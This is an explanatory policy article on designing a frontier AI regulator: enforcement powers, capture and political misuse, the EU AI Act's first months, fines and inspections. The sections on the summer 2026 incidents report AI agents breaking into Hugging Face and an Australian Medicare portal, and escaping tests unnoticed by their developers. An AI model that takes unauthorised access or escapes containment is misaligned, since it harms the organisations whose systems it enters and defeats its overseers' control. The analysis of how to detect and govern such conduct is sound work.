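# Designing a frontier AI regulator: enough power to enforce protections, with limits on abuse by states and companies

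## What is a frontier AI regulator, and in which ways can it fail?

A frontier AI regulator is a body with legal authority to make or enforce binding rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models and the few companies that develop them. The European Union has one. By early December 2026 Australia's government had promised one, a committee of British MPs had called for one, and members of the US Congress had put forward three bills that would each create one. All of these plans face the same difficulty. Companies have a reason to capture a regulator that can inspect them, halt their models and fine them, and a government may use those powers to punish its critics. Removing the powers would reduce both risks, but it would also remove most of the protection.

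The Australian Government's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, a policy advisory for public agencies, defines frontier AI as the most advanced models available, a group that changes as better models are released. A company needs a more precise definition to know whether a law applies to it, so legislators use numerical thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, a state law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and some duties apply only to developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A developer can work out in advance whether it will cross such a threshold. But the operation count measures only the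 computation used in training, so a more efficient training method could leave a dangerous model below the threshold.

### What a regulator does, and what its neighbours do

Regulators make rules, gather information, judge whether companies comply and impose sanctions on those that do not. One body need not do all of this. In New York, the legislature wrote the main rules, and an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services implements them. That office registers large developers and collects their periodic summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 in some cases. In November 2026, the state's Attorney General announced a separate unit for AI enforcement. The EU concentrates more of the work in one body. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, whose AI Office oversees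 these models, has had the power to evaluate them, restrict their market access and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Three other kinds of institution do work that looks similar.

An AI safety institute evaluates models and researches their risks, but usually has no power to compel companies to act. The ministers Ayres and Charlton announced Australia's institute in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* and gave it the tasks of evaluating emerging capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action. A House of Commons committee noted in November 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute has an international reputation for testing but depends on the voluntary cooperation of the companies whose models it tests, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for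 an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The British institute cannot order a developer to hand over a model.

A court issues binding orders, and they are more final than a regulator's. But it waits for someone to bring a case rather than inspecting laboratories itself, and it decides mostly on past events and the evidence the parties supply. Courts also matter to regulation through judicial review, in which they examine whether a public body acted within the law.

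A standards body writes technical specifications, for instance for how to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack. These specifications are not binding until a law, a contract or a regulator adopts them. But a standards body becomes a regulator once companies must submit their models to it in order to do business. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a "Frontier AI Standards Body" modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deployment in the United States (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

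### The incidents of summer 2026

The debate became urgent because of two break-ins by AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. Both break-ins involved agents from OpenAI.

The better-known incident was a break-in at Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI datasets, in July. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) describes it as the most notable of a series of incidents in which OpenAI's models broke into outside companies' online resources.

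The other break-in did little damage. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that on 18 June an agent took information without authorisation from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent had been researching public medical spending. iTnews reported that it reached both public and non-public files, though OpenAI's own review found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor, but his government was angry that it heard nothing until September.

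That delay of about three months had two parts, which call for different rules. OpenAI says it learned of the breach only in August, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A duty to report would have changed nothing before then, because the company did not know what its agent had done, but a duty to monitor agents might have helped. From August to September, the company knew but had not told Canberra. A reporting duty would have addressed that part of the delay, but Australia had none. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion. It was also unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

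On 10 November, Albanese announced that Australia would set up a safety regulator and require companies to report security incidents to the government, as Mayger reported.

### Weakness, capture and misuse

A new regulator can disappoint in three ways.

**It can be too weak to act.** In the Medicare case, no Australian authority could require OpenAI to report what its agent had done. Nguyen and colleagues point out that independent evaluators today see models at the companies' discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. Even a regulator with full legal powers would be weak if it had nobody who could interpret the test results, and most of the people able to test a frontier model work in the private sector. As soon as the government announced its plan, the chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, a professional body, asked where the qualified testers would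 come from, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

**Companies can capture it.** Regulatory capture happens when an industry's influence turns a regulator's decisions away from the public interest. A suspected case came to light in November 2026, when *The New York Times* reported that US Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, for suspected smuggling. According to the report, this continued until lawyers for Megaspeed's supplier, the chipmaker Nvidia, contacted the agents, after which the case went to the Justice Department. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays the report and adds that Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Passing a smuggling case to prosecutors can also be an escalation, so the sequence of events proves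 little by itself, which illustrates how hard it is to establish capture from outside.

**A government can misuse a regulator's powers.** Political misuse means using a public power for a purpose other than the one it was granted for, such as punishing a critic. A possible example is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), an opinion piece, treats this as a makeshift use of a law written for other purposes. It does not show that the department acted in bad faith, and the national security risks the department cited may have been real. But when a government uses such a law to restrict a company and lifts the restriction after private negotiations, outsiders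 have little way to tell whether it was protecting the public or pressuring the company.

Weak and captured regulators look alike from outside because neither acts against the company, but they need different remedies. New powers help when officials want to act but lack the authority. They do little when officials choose not to use the powers they already have, and may even let a favoured company use the regulator against its rivals. In that case capture is also misuse, because the state is using its force to serve a company's interests.

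### Why a remedy for one failure can worsen another

The most familiar safeguard against political misuse of a regulator is to remove ministers' control over it. If a parliament gives the head of the regulator a fixed term and forbids ministers to direct individual decisions, a minister can no longer order an investigation of a company whose chief executive has criticised the government, or have one dropped for a company that has been generous to it. But this also weakens a democratic check. It restricts an honest minister who sees the regulator drifting towards the industry's view, and voters who want stricter enforcement have nobody to vote out.

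Under the Commons committee's proposal, ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the resulting requirements. This division seems right because it leaves value judgements to elected politicians but keeps them out of individual cases. A minister could still set the level of acceptable risk to suit a particular company, although favouritism is harder to hide in a general rule than in a single decision.

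Funding creates a similar conflict. A levy on AI companies would supplement a regulator's small public budget, but it would also make the regulator dependent on the companies it oversees. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with credit-rating agencies, which charged the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to address the conflict with a board on which public governors outnumber industry representatives. Critics still worry that the public members' own interests shift over time and change the board's priorities, which Nguyen and colleagues call "composition drift". Nguyen and colleagues propose spending industry money on shared testing tools and none of it on writing safety specifications.

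Hiring is also difficult. A regulator that recruits from the developers gets people who understand the models, but some of them expect to go back to those companies. If it doesn't, it may have to rely on the companies' own account of their test results.

Intelligence services know what hostile states are attempting, so their help would also strengthen a regulator. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an evaluation body could in effect become a branch of those services, without the protections that apply to the real ones. They also warn of the opposite error, in which nobody examines capabilities that matter for national security and the United States first learns of them from an adversary.

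A smaller example comes from Australia, where a parliamentary committee on AI published its final report shortly before December. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee recommended barring regulators from basing penalties on information that companies must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise companies based on what they found. A company with less to fear from its own report will presumably file it sooner and more frankly. The drawback is that the regulator must sometimes prove by other means what the company has already admitted.

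All these conflicts become more serious as a regulator gains power, because people have more reason to lobby a body that can act. But misuse can also happen in a country without a strong AI regulator. The United States had no such regulator in June 2026, and its government used another law instead.

### Independence is one thing and accountability another

Discussions of regulators often conflate independence and accountability. Independence means that rules on appointment, removal, money and staff protect a regulator from direction by government or industry, mainly before it makes a decision. Accountability is the duty to explain decisions, mainly after making them, to a body that can correct them or impose consequences.

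A body can be both independent and accountable. Many central banks come close. No minister tells the governor where to set interest rates, but the governor must defend the choice before a parliamentary committee. Without the hearings, the published reasons and the possibility of a court challenge, these banks would be independent but unaccountable.

A regulator inside a ministry is more accountable but less independent, because it takes direction from a politician who answers for it to the legislature. All three bills before the US Congress would place the new regulator in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Under that bill, the Commerce Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Congress can summon the Secretary and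 courts can review the order, but the president can dismiss the Secretary.

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, comes closest to having neither quality. It began work in October 2026 and told AI laboratories to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). It is part of the president's administration, and its main instrument is a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Because the accord is not a statute, it gives courts no legal standard for reviewing the task force's requests. The requests still carry weight. Hashim and colleagues remark that one of the bills, which would require approval before any release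 of an advanced model, would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The task force does not entirely lack both qualities, since Congress can still hold hearings.

A regulator can also be independent of the government but not of the companies it regulates, or the reverse. An industry-funded body modeled on FINRA may be distant from the White House but close to the companies, while the opposite may be true of a unit in the Commerce Department.

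### The position in December 2026

Of the four jurisdictions in the table, only the EU has a central regulator that can bind frontier developers under a law written for AI. The US federal approach is largely voluntary, and the binding duties come from the states. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* sets out these state duties: California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. British policy still relies on requests to companies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

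| Jurisdiction | Body that exists | Body under proposal | Can the existing body bind companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | European Commission, through its AI Office | None needed for this purpose | Yes, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan) |
| US | Super Intelligence Force; state authorities | A regulator in the Commerce Department, in three bills (Hashim and colleagues) | The task force cannot under the accord; states can under their own laws |
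| UK | AI Security Institute | A separate statutory regulator, on a Commons committee's recommendation | No; it relies on voluntary cooperation (Society for Computers & Law) |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | An AI safety regulator, in legislation planned for 2027 (Reuters) | No; the proposed regulator could impose penalties |

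## Which powers does a regulator need to prevent harm?

To prevent harm, a regulator must be able to find out about dangers, check what companies tell it and make them fix the problems it finds. The best example of these powers is the EU's AI Act, which is already in force. Article 88 gives the European Commission the exclusive power to enforce the Act's duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Articles 89 to 93 cover monitoring, complaints, requests for information, model evaluations and corrective measures, and Article 101 covers fines. The Act has no licensing requirement or criminal penalties for these models, so the examples of those two powers below come from elsewhere.

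### The powers in order of severity

Incident reporting is the mildest power. It addresses harm that has begun, or nearly began, and could recur at another company. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Without a reporting duty, a government may not learn of an incident for weeks, as happened in Australia after the Medicare breach. But the duty doesn't guarantee complete information. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November 2026 that companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overview. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she said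 the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press.

A regulator can use information requests to find weaknesses before they cause an incident. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires providers to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. Without this power, a regulator sees only what each company chooses to show. It also needs some idea of what to ask, which it can get from two sources. Article 89 lets companies that build products on someone else's model complain about the model's provider, and Article 90 lets a scientific panel of independent experts alert the AI Office to a concrete risk.

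Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a complaints tool that anyone can use, but not to report breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. Engineers, contractors and other insiders can report through a separate whistleblower inbox, where they can answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous. That inbox may matter more than the public tool, since outsiders usually can't see an unsafe practice inside a laboratory until it has effects elsewhere.

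A regulator needs the power to inspect and test models because a company's documents can honestly describe a safeguard that doesn't work. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when it lacks the information to judge compliance or is investigating a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may ask for access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for the ability to change the system's state during a test. It can ask for as much access as the provider gives its own employees. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did, because a company that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them.

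The Act gives the AI Office more limited powers to visit premises. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, the Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model. Its powers over the models themselves cover documents, testing and access. An evaluator with the weights can learn what a model can do, but may learn little about whether staff follow the containment procedures or how often they override them. Access to the hosting infrastructure reveals some of this, but not all of it.

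Corrective orders deal with dangers that the regulator has found and the company has not removed. Without the power to issue them, a regulator could punish a company for a broken safeguard but could not get it repaired. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine. If the provider offers commitments to fix the problem, the Commission can make them binding. The 2026 regulation adds interim measures for urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market on a prima facie finding of infringement.

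Fines deter violations that would otherwise be profitable. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu as *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*), the Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently did any of four things: broke the Act's relevant provisions, failed to answer a request for information or answered it misleadingly, failed to carry out a measure under Article 93, or refused access for an evaluation. The last three are ways of obstructing the regulator. Its milder powers depend on fines for obstruction, because a company could otherwise ignore a request for information without penalty.

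Licensing is meant to prevent harm that nobody can reverse. The other powers described so far, except urgent interim measures, tend to apply after a company has made its decision. That is too late if the company has published a model's weights, because it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded, even under Article 93. Licensing shifts the burden of proof to the company, which must show that its model is acceptably safe before it may proceed. One of the bills before the US Congress would require this kind of approval. However, a slow or overcautious licensing office delays useful products along with dangerous ones, and established companies can afford the application process more easily than new ones. Companies in this sector release new models every few months, so an office that takes six months to decide would in practice limit how quickly the industry could release them, even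 if the legislature did not intend this.

Criminal liability allows the state to punish an executive who deceives an inspector, even if that person has left the company by the time its shareholders pay a fine. Britain's Online Safety Act, a 2023 law on internet platforms, offers a narrow model. A senior manager can be prosecuted for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the company from committing certain offences related to the regulator's information notices. Prosecuting people for that kind of failure seems better than prosecuting them for what an AI system does. Computer-crime laws typically require that somebody knowingly gained access, and when an agent breaks into a website by itself, it may be hard to find a person who knew. A legal non-profit is already suing OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Bot Mutiny's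 *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Prosecution is also the most dangerous power to give a government that wants to frighten a critic, which is a reason to confine it to deliberate deception and concealment.

### The EU's first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. A Commission official quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said each company had informed the Commission directly before its incident became public. This is compatible with Virkkunen's later remark about the press, because she was speaking of more incidents, at more than two companies.

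The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, most likely on the 24th. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also fits an interview of 26 August in which Virkkunen said the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. The law-firm article on Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be wrong because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received the requests.

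Companies had to answer the letters, which went to providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists failure to comply with an Article 91 request as a ground for fining these providers. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and in some other parts of EU law a company may decline a simple request. The Mondaq article describes such a rule within the AI Act, but for AI systems, not general-purpose models. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that stays silent receives a second request and risks a fine only after that. Article 101 does not mention a second request, so this seems to be how the Commission escalates, not a limit on the duty to answer.

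Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission was asking the developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored use after release. The Commission also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data.

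In October the dispute moved to the summer's break-ins. On the 14th, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) relays the Euronews report, without having independently verified it, that the companies had volunteered documents and the AI Office had judged them insufficient. On Friday 6 November the office sent both companies further questions. According to ECO, it asked this time how many incidents there had been and which of them had occurred in Europe. It also asked which models were involved. Virkkunen said that the companies had answered the earlier requests and that her officials were analysing the replies. She added that the first steps are always requests, though formal investigations are possible.

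As far as public reporting shows, the AI Office had not gone beyond asking questions by early December. Four months is a short time to judge a regulator, and starting with questions is sensible. But in November, three months after gaining its powers, the office was still asking two of the world's best-known AI companies basic questions, such as how many times their agents had escaped.

Staffing may explain part of this. Pisonero Hernández reported before August, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

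### Does the Act reach a model that is still in testing?

The break-ins happened during tests, and Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from a test, and that it would be hard to argue that an escape counts as putting the agent into service.

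An anonymous Commission official gave Euronews a different reading, according to Bot Mutiny. The official said that the Commission will not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Euronews. Virkkunen went further and told Reuters that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, according to Cointelegraph's *La responsabile tecnologica dell'UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi*.

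The plain words of the exemption support Scannell, but the Commission can point to Article 55, which obliges providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The two provisions are consistent if the duty covers how a company developed a model that it now sells in Europe, while the exemption protects a model that it has not yet released. On that reading, a court might well accept the Commission's authority over a released model that escaped during a later test, but reject it over an unreleased prototype.

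Even if the official's reading is accepted and the Act starts to apply at the moment of escape, the AI Office could ask why the containment failed but could not have ordered the company to improve it beforehand. By contrast, governments inspect a virus laboratory's seals and air filters while the virus is still inside. Legislators elsewhere can avoid this problem by attaching duties to the training or internal use of a model above a threshold, as New York does for internal use. The EU would probably have to amend its exemption to be sure of the same result.

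### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic calculation in 1968. A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it expects to pay. A fine deters it when

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the probability that the regulator detects the breach and imposes the fine, *F* is the size of the fine and *G* is the gain from the breach.

A hypothetical company with a turnover of €40 billion would face a maximum fine of €1.2 billion under the AI Act's 3% cap. If skipping a required safety evaluation let it release a model two months early and earn an extra €300 million, it would break even when *p*, its chance of paying the full fine, was 300 divided by 1,200, or 25%. The fine would not deter the company if it estimated *p* to be lower than that.

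To punish a breach, the regulator must notice it, prove that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and defend its decision in court. If the chances of these are 50%, 60% and 80%, then *p* is 24%, just below the 25% needed for deterrence, and the breach is profitable. The 25% threshold also assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum fine. If the fine were €400 million, a third of the maximum, *p* would have to be 75%. The company will also discount the fine because it collects the gain at once and would pay years later.

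Turnover is also a poor basis for fines in an industry where some companies' valuations far exceed their sales. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover below €500 million therefore risks at most €15 million. If such a young laboratory had the same €300 million to gain, perhaps through a higher valuation in its next funding round, it would gain more than it lost by breaking the rule, even if it were certain to be caught. For the larger company, that would be true only if the gain exceeded €1.2 billion.

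Corrective orders can fill some of this gap. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system until the company can prove compliance may hurt more than a one-time penalty. For example, if the invented company gets a quarter of its turnover from the EU, withdrawing its products there for three months would cost it €2.5 billion in sales, about twice the maximum fine. The loss in profit would be smaller, because the company would save some running costs. But a withdrawal also hurts every hospital and business that relies on the model, and companies know that this makes the regulator reluctant to order one.

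The formula fits less directly when harm results from carelessness. Nothing in the public record suggests that OpenAI decided to break into Hugging Face because it expected to profit. The relevant decision was the earlier one about how much money and time to spend on containment. In such a case, *G* is the money and time the company saved, and a fine works by making carelessness more expensive. Fines are inadequate for the gravest harms, because a company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth. They therefore have no financial reason to guard against the part of a disaster that exceeds that amount. Legal economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It is the best argument for powers that a regulator can use before harm occurs, and it holds even if detection is perfect.

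### Escalation

Many companies, unlike Becker's calculating one, comply because they think they should, or care about their reputation, or have never considered doing otherwise. A regulator that treats them all as cheats may turn some of them into opponents. The lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite built their theory around this mixture of motives in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They picture a regulator's responses as a pyramid, with persuasion, where most of the work takes place, at the base. Above it come warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and finally its revocation. The regulator starts at the base, moves up when a company resists and comes back down when it cooperates.

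Severe sanctions work mostly as a threat. A company will take a friendly suggestion more seriously if it knows that refusing could eventually bring severe sanctions, so a regulator that can credibly impose them can use milder measures most of the time. The regulator also needs intermediate sanctions. If officials can only send a warning letter or impose a total ban, companies will guess, often correctly, that officials will never dare to use the ban.

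The AI Act resembles such a pyramid. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" before it makes a formal request or takes a measure. It can then move to binding questions, an evaluation, corrective measures, fines and removal from the market. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative, and the letters of 24 August were the first step up. Sending a second letter before any fine for not replying is another small step.

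Starting at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid makes sense when an early mistake is survivable and the regulator will meet the company again. The AI Office will deal with the same few frontier AI companies for years, but an early mistake may not be survivable. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black pointed out in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that where the risk is catastrophic, a regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels. The interim measures in the Commission's 2026 regulation allow this. Escalation also requires officials to know whether a company is cooperating, and they can't take the company's word for it. A developer that answers every letter promptly may still have a containment problem that it hasn't noticed.

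### How much discretion should officials have?

A regulator needs judgement to decide when to escalate or ease enforcement, and whether a laboratory's containment is good enough. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, by Peter Wills, examines supervision, the most discretionary form of regulation. Wills defines it as a government giving its staff the power to gather information and considerable freedom in how they respond. In many countries, for example, bank supervisors read internal papers, talk to managers, and press for changes before a bank has broken any specific rule.

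Wills acknowledges that supervisors hold real power, sometimes with little accountability. He therefore argues that a government should grant them discretion only where no other form of regulation can achieve its aim, the aim matters more than the risk of trusting officials, and supervision could succeed. He concludes that supervising frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta meets these conditions, because no other approach can both contain the risks and preserve the benefits.

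There is a good case for giving a regulator discretion. A detailed rule about how to isolate a test environment may be out of date before it takes effect, and courts impose liability only after the harm has happened. A general duty to "mitigate systemic risks" lasts longer, but it means little until someone uses discretion to decide what it requires of a particular model.

The necessity condition is more useful if legislators apply it to each power separately. Incident reporting needs little discretion. A law can set a 72-hour deadline and a penalty for missing it, which leaves officials little room to favour one company or harass another. The same is true of duties to answer questions or grant access. Officials do need discretion to judge whether a safeguard is adequate or a new capability is dangerous, because legislators can't specify the answers in advance. A regulator designed this way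 would have wide discretion over what it examines, but much less over how it punishes companies.

Wills's last condition, that supervision could succeed, is the most open to doubt because it requires supervisors who understand the models about as well as the people they supervise. It is unclear whether the AI Office has that expertise yet, since it has 40 safety staff and supervises several companies that each employ many more specialists.

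### What two experiments found about inspections

Evidence on inspections is hard to interpret because inspectors tend to visit workplaces where things have already gone wrong. Inspected workplaces may therefore look more dangerous than others, or may seem to improve simply because a bad year is usually followed by a more ordinary one. Two studies avoided this problem by using inspections that a regulator had assigned at random.

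David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied California's workplace safety agency in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). The agency chose some of its inspection sites in hazardous industries by lottery. The researchers compared 409 workplaces it picked with 409 similar, eligible workplaces it did not. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no evidence that inspection reduced employment, sales or a company's chances of survival.

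*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers roughly doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen half of 960 industrial plants, and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and the extra inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the visits that officials had chosen themselves. When officials chose, they concentrated on the plants they expected to be dirtiest, some of which could receive ten visits a year, while half of all plants got less than one. Using a statistical model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that inspections targeted by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

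The findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. In California, a random inspection helped compared with no random inspection. In Gujarat, the regulator was already inspecting, and additional random visits were less effective than the ones its officials would have chosen, because the officials knew something about who was polluting.

Not all of this carries over to frontier AI. A regulator with a handful of companies can inspect them all, so it only has to choose which models, test environments or months of logs to examine. The measured benefits are also for frequent, countable harms. Injuries happen every week in hazardous industries, so researchers could detect a 9.4% drop across 818 workplaces. Nobody could detect an effect of that size among five AI companies, least of all on catastrophes that may never occur. A regulator could count containment failures instead,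 but the count would rise at first as closer inspection uncovered failures that companies had missed.

The Gujarat result is the more relevant of the two to an AI regulator, and it supports Wills up to a point. Discretion was valuable there because officials had a good idea of where to look. The AI Office, which learned of some incidents from newspapers, doesn't have that knowledge yet. More freedom to choose targets would help it little until it gets that knowledge from reporting, whistleblowers and its own tests. In the meantime, some random checks would be useful even in such a small sector. A company that can't predict which logs an inspector will ask for has to keep all of them in order, and an official who chooses companies by lot can't be accused of picking one for political reasons.

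## How do companies gain control over their regulators?

Inspectors learn where to look largely from the companies they inspect, and this dependence gives the companies influence. But the theory of regulatory capture began with a simpler cause, the unequal stakes that companies and the public have in regulation.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose that weakening a testing rule would save each of three AI developers €100 million a year and cost 400 million people an expected €1 each. The public would lose €400 million, more than the €300 million the companies would gain. But few people will spend an afternoon writing to a legislator over €1, while each developer could spend tens of millions on lobbying and still profit.

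Aviation and medicine have many strict safety rules, although Stigler's theory, taken literally, implies that such rules should be rare. One reason is that a disaster can make millions of voters care about a subject at once, without anyone organising them.

Companies also have information that officials lack. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance and ask the dominant technology companies for help, although those companies have an interest in the answer. Businesses may also be better at using formal consultations. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared more than 30 US federal rules with almost 1,700 public comments on the drafts. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but not as other commenters wanted. This could indicate undue influence, or businesses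 may have sent better evidence.

A regulator may depend on the industry for staff as well, and its officials may come to share the industry's outlook. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture need not involve corruption. An official who spends every week with engineers she admires may sincerely come to think that a rule they dislike is naive. There would be no record of a payment or threat, and she might be right about the rule.

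### What would prove capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for proving capture. Anyone who alleges it must first say what the public interest required, in terms that others can challenge. They must then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this shift and took action that could plausibly have caused it.

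A rule may be lax because officials lack money or dislike regulation, so a lax rule alone doesn't show that companies control the regulator. Heavy lobbying doesn't show it either, since lobbying can fail and can support a good rule. In the Megaspeed smuggling case, the reported contact between Nvidia's lawyers and the investigators would count as industry action, but nobody has shown that it weakened the case.

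### What AI policy experts reported in 2024

Wei, Ezell and colleagues used a similar definition to study American AI policy in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Their framework has 15 mechanisms of influence.

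| Kind of influence | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Taking part in policymaking | Advocacy; procedural obstruction, such as repeated lawsuits |
| Incentives | Donations, gifts and bribes; private threats; staff movement between government and industry |
| Information | Agenda-setting; selective release or withholding of information; flooding officials with material |
| Culture | Shared group identity; personal networks; deference to status |
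| Influence through others | Academics; private auditors and standards bodies; public relations; journalists |

Agenda-setting came up in 15 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, more than any other mechanism. One example was the claim that the United States must avoid regulating AI in order to win a race with China. Advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academics in 10 and control of information in nine. Only four experts considered donations and gifts an important mechanism at the time. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

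The counts measure how many interviews raised a mechanism, not how often companies used it or whether it changed a decision. The interviewers' list of mechanisms may have prompted some answers, and the sample was not random. Most of the experts did not believe companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors.

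The study is best read as a record of the period when its interviews took place. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were not yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI at that time, and AI companies have since become much more active in American politics.

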